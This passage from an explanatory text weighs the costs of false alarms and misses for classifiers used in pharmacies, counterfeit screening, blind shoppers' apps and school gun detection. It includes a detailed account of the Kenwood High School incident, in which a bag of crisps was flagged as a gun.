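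At first, a false alarm only makes the pharmacist look again. But the example has six false alarms for at most one real one, and a pharmacist who has found nothing wrong the last 20 times may look less carefully the next time. If half of the real alarms end in a careless second look, $m$ is 0.5 and the camera prevents only half as much harm. Lowering the threshold further could then let more errors through, because the extra alarms make each review less reliable. You and Lin also caution that automation reduces only particular errors and may introduce new ones by changing people's work.

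Pharmacies can guard against mix-ups without a classifier by storing look-alike medicines apart, marking them with colours, or using tall-man lettering, which prints the differing parts of two similar names in capitals. A barcode scan is a more independent check than another photo because it does not depend on how the tablets look, but You and Lin note that barcode systems at the patient's bedside still face technical difficulties. A pharmacy may have hours to correct a mistake before the patient takes the first tablet, whereas a nurse who has just filled a syringe may have seconds.

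### Screening for counterfeits

Accepting a fake medicine as genuine can leave a patient untreated, and so can rejecting a genuine one if the clinic has no other supply. An assessment of false alarms should therefore count harm to patients as well as the seller's losses.

Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 consignments, 20 of them fake, with the same accuracy as the users of the CD3+ device in Ghana. Those users caught every bad sample but passed only 53% of the good ones.

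| Consignments | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 980 genuine | 519 | 461 |
| 20 fake | 0 | 20 |

If the inspector destroyed everything that failed, 461 lawful consignments would go with the 20 fakes. If the inspector held them for a chemical test instead, the screening would still spare the laboratory more than half of the consignments, at the price of a delay for the rest. The device would then be useful despite its false alarms, as long as the laboratory works fast enough that patients don't run out of medicine. (The Ghanaian test was small, so neither rate is precise.)

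A buyer who receives a fake handbag or polo shirt mostly loses money, which an online marketplace can refund. A seller whom the marketplace wrongly blocks loses income until it restores the account, and may lose regular customers for good. The harms from these two errors are closer in size than they are for malaria tablets, so a threshold suited to the tablets would block far too many honest sellers.

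The marketplace chooses the threshold but bears little of either loss, so appeals are important. A seller can send an invoice or the supplier's name as evidence of where the item came from. Another photo of the bag would mostly repeat what the classifier has already examined. Invoices can be false, so the marketplace would need to confirm them with the supplier.

### Shoppers who cannot see the package

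Blind people can use a phone app to identify the product they are holding. A sighted person can check the app's answer against the label, but a blind person may not discover a mistake until they open the package, and perhaps not even then if the wrong soup smells much like the right one. For most groceries, the result is an unwanted meal. If the product is a box of tablets or contains something the person is allergic to, the mistake can cause injury before anyone notices it.

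Frequent use makes even a small error rate noticeable. Someone who checks about five packages a day with an app that is right 95% of the time would get about 91 wrong answers a year. If the app instead declined to answer for one photo in ten and was right 99% of the time on the others, it would give about 16 wrong answers a year and request about 183 new photos. That is fewer than three extra photos for each error avoided, which is worthwhile for medicine and probably also for groceries such as soup.

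The user can't see that a thumb covers the flavour, so an app that just asks for "another picture" may get the same one again. Asking them to move their fingers or turn the carton round would work better. Reading the visible words aloud is also useful but can mislead. If a thumb covers "and basil" on carton B, the app would correctly read "tomato", and the user would reasonably think it was carton A.

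Tests of multimodal models have had mixed results. Most of the models in *Beyond the Visible* tended not to report that something was hidden, which is a problem in an app whose users rely on that warning.

The results of PURE, the test with pairs of online listings, are more encouraging for a shopper checking whether a bottle is the same shampoo as last time. The most accurate models were much more likely to reject a true match than to accept a false one. A shopper using such a model might often put back the right bottle, which is annoying, but would less often take home the wrong one.

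The user can check in other ways at home. A barcode identifies the flavour if the user can find it and aim the camera at it. A sighted friend can look at the carton over a video call. Someone who regularly buys both soups can put a rubber band round every carton of B when a sighted person is there to help, and then tell the soups apart by touch, without a camera.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

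In October 2025, a mistake about a packaged product led police to point guns at teenagers. The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, had installed software from Omnilert in 2023 that searches security camera images for guns. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the software covers about 9,500 cameras under a three-year, $2.6 million contract.

On the evening of 20 October, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, and the company's staff approved the alert after looking at an image. The table follows the timeline that Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published. The dispatch time comes from the complaint in the students' later lawsuit, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* recounts it.

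| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | A dispatcher sends officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The students allege that at least six police cars came, and that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead describes officers detaining all four and searching one. The officers found no weapon.

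#### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The second check worked, and within two minutes three people with the authority to cancel the alert had done so. But the alert had also gone to others. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the case, counted 15 recipients, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The school system says it sends these notifications to other staff only to keep them informed.

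The principal opened the alert on her phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. The investigators wrote that someone zooming in on the student's hand could overlook the text message that cancelled the alert. But the students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation.

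He also asks why none of the ten police recipients told the officers heading to the school that the object was a bag of crisps. The students allege that those officers also had the picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in Omnilert's app rather than in text messages, and that staff and police train together twice a year. The district told investigators it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records. It accepted the recommendations and, The Banner reports, retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

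In terms of the formula, the district had planned for a small $C_{\text{review}}$ and assumed that $e$ was zero. Each extra recipient could spot a mistaken cancellation, which lowers $m$, but could also pass a false alarm to the police. If the alert had changed to "cancelled" on every screen, recipients could still have spotted mistaken cancellations, and most would not have passed on a false alarm.

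#### What the camera saw

Accounts of what caused the false alarm differ. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, an Omnilert spokesman blames the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. He adds that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the image by police, says it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, near his hip or pocket, and that an unidentified item extended slightly beyond his fingers.

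If that is right, the hand hid most of the object, and the visible part could have belonged to several things. A thumb over a flavour strip causes the same difficulty. According to the complaint, the three officials still recognised a bag of crisps. They had received a short video as well as the image, and the extra frames may have shown what the image did not. Omnilert's reviewers approved the alert from an image, so they may have had less to go on.

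According to the complaint, the software's confidence was 90%, but nothing in the system's record in Baltimore County suggests that this meant a 90% probability of a gun.

#### Were 99% of the alerts false?

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the inspector general found 99% of the county's alerts to be false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar figure to the lawsuit, which cites the inspector general. The Banner, reporting directly on the investigation, states the finding more narrowly, saying that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the system had sent since 2023 required staff to alert the police.

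Some alerts that need no police call may be correct, since the software might find a toy gun or a police officer's pistol. Police can also be called to a false alert. In 2025, they responded to a reported gun at Parkville High, another school in the county, and found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The share of false alerts could therefore be somewhat above or below 99%, but it was almost certainly very high, because guns in schools are rare and the system examines an enormous number of images.

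The students' lawyer claims that the county gets 12 false alarms a day. Across 9,500 cameras, that would be about one per camera every two years. If the software examined one image per camera each second, it would raise one false alarm for every 68 million images. Even at that rate, nearly all of the alarms would be false, and almost no classifier of packaged products comes close to an error rate that low.

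Omnilert defends sending anything that could be a gun to trained reviewers by arguing that missing a real one is the worst possible outcome. This is reasonable if a false alarm takes up only a minute of a few officials' time. Fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police, so the reviews are worthwhile if the district values one real warning at more than about 100 reviews, as most parents surely would. False alarms are more serious if they can lead to an armed response. Twelve false alarms a day is 4,380 a year, so if one in 1,000 got past review, police would mistakenly arrive with guns drawn about four times a year.

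#### Who bore the cost

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the head of school safety and police officers. They allege unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, among other things. They want damages and a ban on the county's use of Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the allegations.

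The complaint also quotes messages in which the principal and the school's police officer allegedly joked about the crisps after the search. The people who handle an alarm may find an error trivial even when it has frightened the people it affected. Allen's grandfather told The Banner in November 2025 that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him.

All four students are Black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it does not use a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. That describes how the designers meant it to work, but software that does not use race can still make more errors for one group, for example because its cameras record dark skin less clearly. Determining whether this software does so would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather also doubts that the principal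 would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not resolve.

Omnilert has changed its position. In October 2025, a spokesperson said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the system had "operated as designed". Thirteen months later, the company told WMAR-2 News that the students' experience should not have happened, that it was truly sorry, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert is reviewing the complaint. The district still uses the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

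### The gun at Antioch High School

Nine months before the events at Kenwood, the same company's software failed to detect a real gun. In January 2025, a gunman opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killed one student and then shot himself. Omnilert was running on the school's cameras, under a $1 million contract the school district approved in 2023, but it raised no alert before the shooting.

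Futurism reports that Omnilert's chief executive said the positions of the gunman and the gun had kept the weapon out of view, so the software had not failed to recognise it. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company said the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. If the gun was out of every camera's view, better software would not have found it, and a lower detection threshold would only have produced more false alarms elsewhere. If the gun was visible but small in the image, a better camera or a more sensitive detector might have helped.

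On 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student grazed in the arm by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the company that installed its gun-detection system. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about the system's limits while advertising "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". A school that believes such claims may cut back on other precautions, leaving it less protected when the system misses a gun.

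The harm caused by missing a gun depends on what an alert would have achieved. If the gunman draws his weapon a few seconds before firing, even a perfect alert leaves hardly any time to act. David Riedman, who maintains a database of US school shootings, told the news site Ars Technica that he had never seen one where a lack of notification was the problem. $C_{\text{miss}}$ counts only the harm that an alert could have prevented, so on that view it is much smaller than the harm of the shooting, and schools would do more good by spending the money on counsellors. His argument is weaker when a camera spots a gun in the car park several minutes before anyone fires it.

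Other systems show how much the action after an alarm matters. A Florida middle school went into lockdown when software from ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. ZeroEyes employs analysts to confirm each detection before it notifies anyone, but Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this check apparently failed. The company has published little about how often its system is wrong.

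Baltimore City's school district uses Evolv weapons scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 morning entries trigger an alert, or some 4,200 a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. If checking a bag takes 30 seconds, the alerts take 35 hours of staff time each morning, or about 78 minutes per school.

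The false alarm rate is far higher than Omnilert's, but each alarm delays a student only briefly, because staff can look in the bag at the door. School officials believe that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. The figures are consistent with that, but could also mean that there were few weapons to begin with or that the scanners missed some. US regulators have alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in several schools.

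### The applications compared

| Application | Cost of a miss or wrong answer | Cost of a false alarm | How common is the target? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Best second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging at a till | Customer overpays or shop loses money | Short wait for a cashier | Varies with the products | Yes, if someone notices | Barcode |
| Theft at a till | Shop loses the goods | Honest customer faces an accusation | Usually a small share of baskets | Lost goods, sometimes; an accusation, hardly | Discreet look at the basket |
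| Shelf count | Empty shelf or surplus stock | Wasted recount | Look-alikes are common | Yes | Count by hand |
| Dispensing medicine | Patient takes the wrong drug or dose | Pharmacist looks again | Rare | Often not, once the patient has taken it | Barcode |
| Counterfeit medicine | Patient goes untreated | Seller loses stock and patients may lose supply | From rare to about half of samples | Often not | Chemical test |
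| Blind shopper's app | User eats or takes the wrong product | Another photo | Look-alikes are common | Yes for most groceries, perhaps not for medicine | Barcode or a sighted helper |
| Guns in schools | People may die if an alert would have helped | From a minute's review to an armed police stop | Fewer than 1% of one county's alerts needed police | No for deaths, only partly for a police stop | Trained reviewers whose cancellation reaches everyone |
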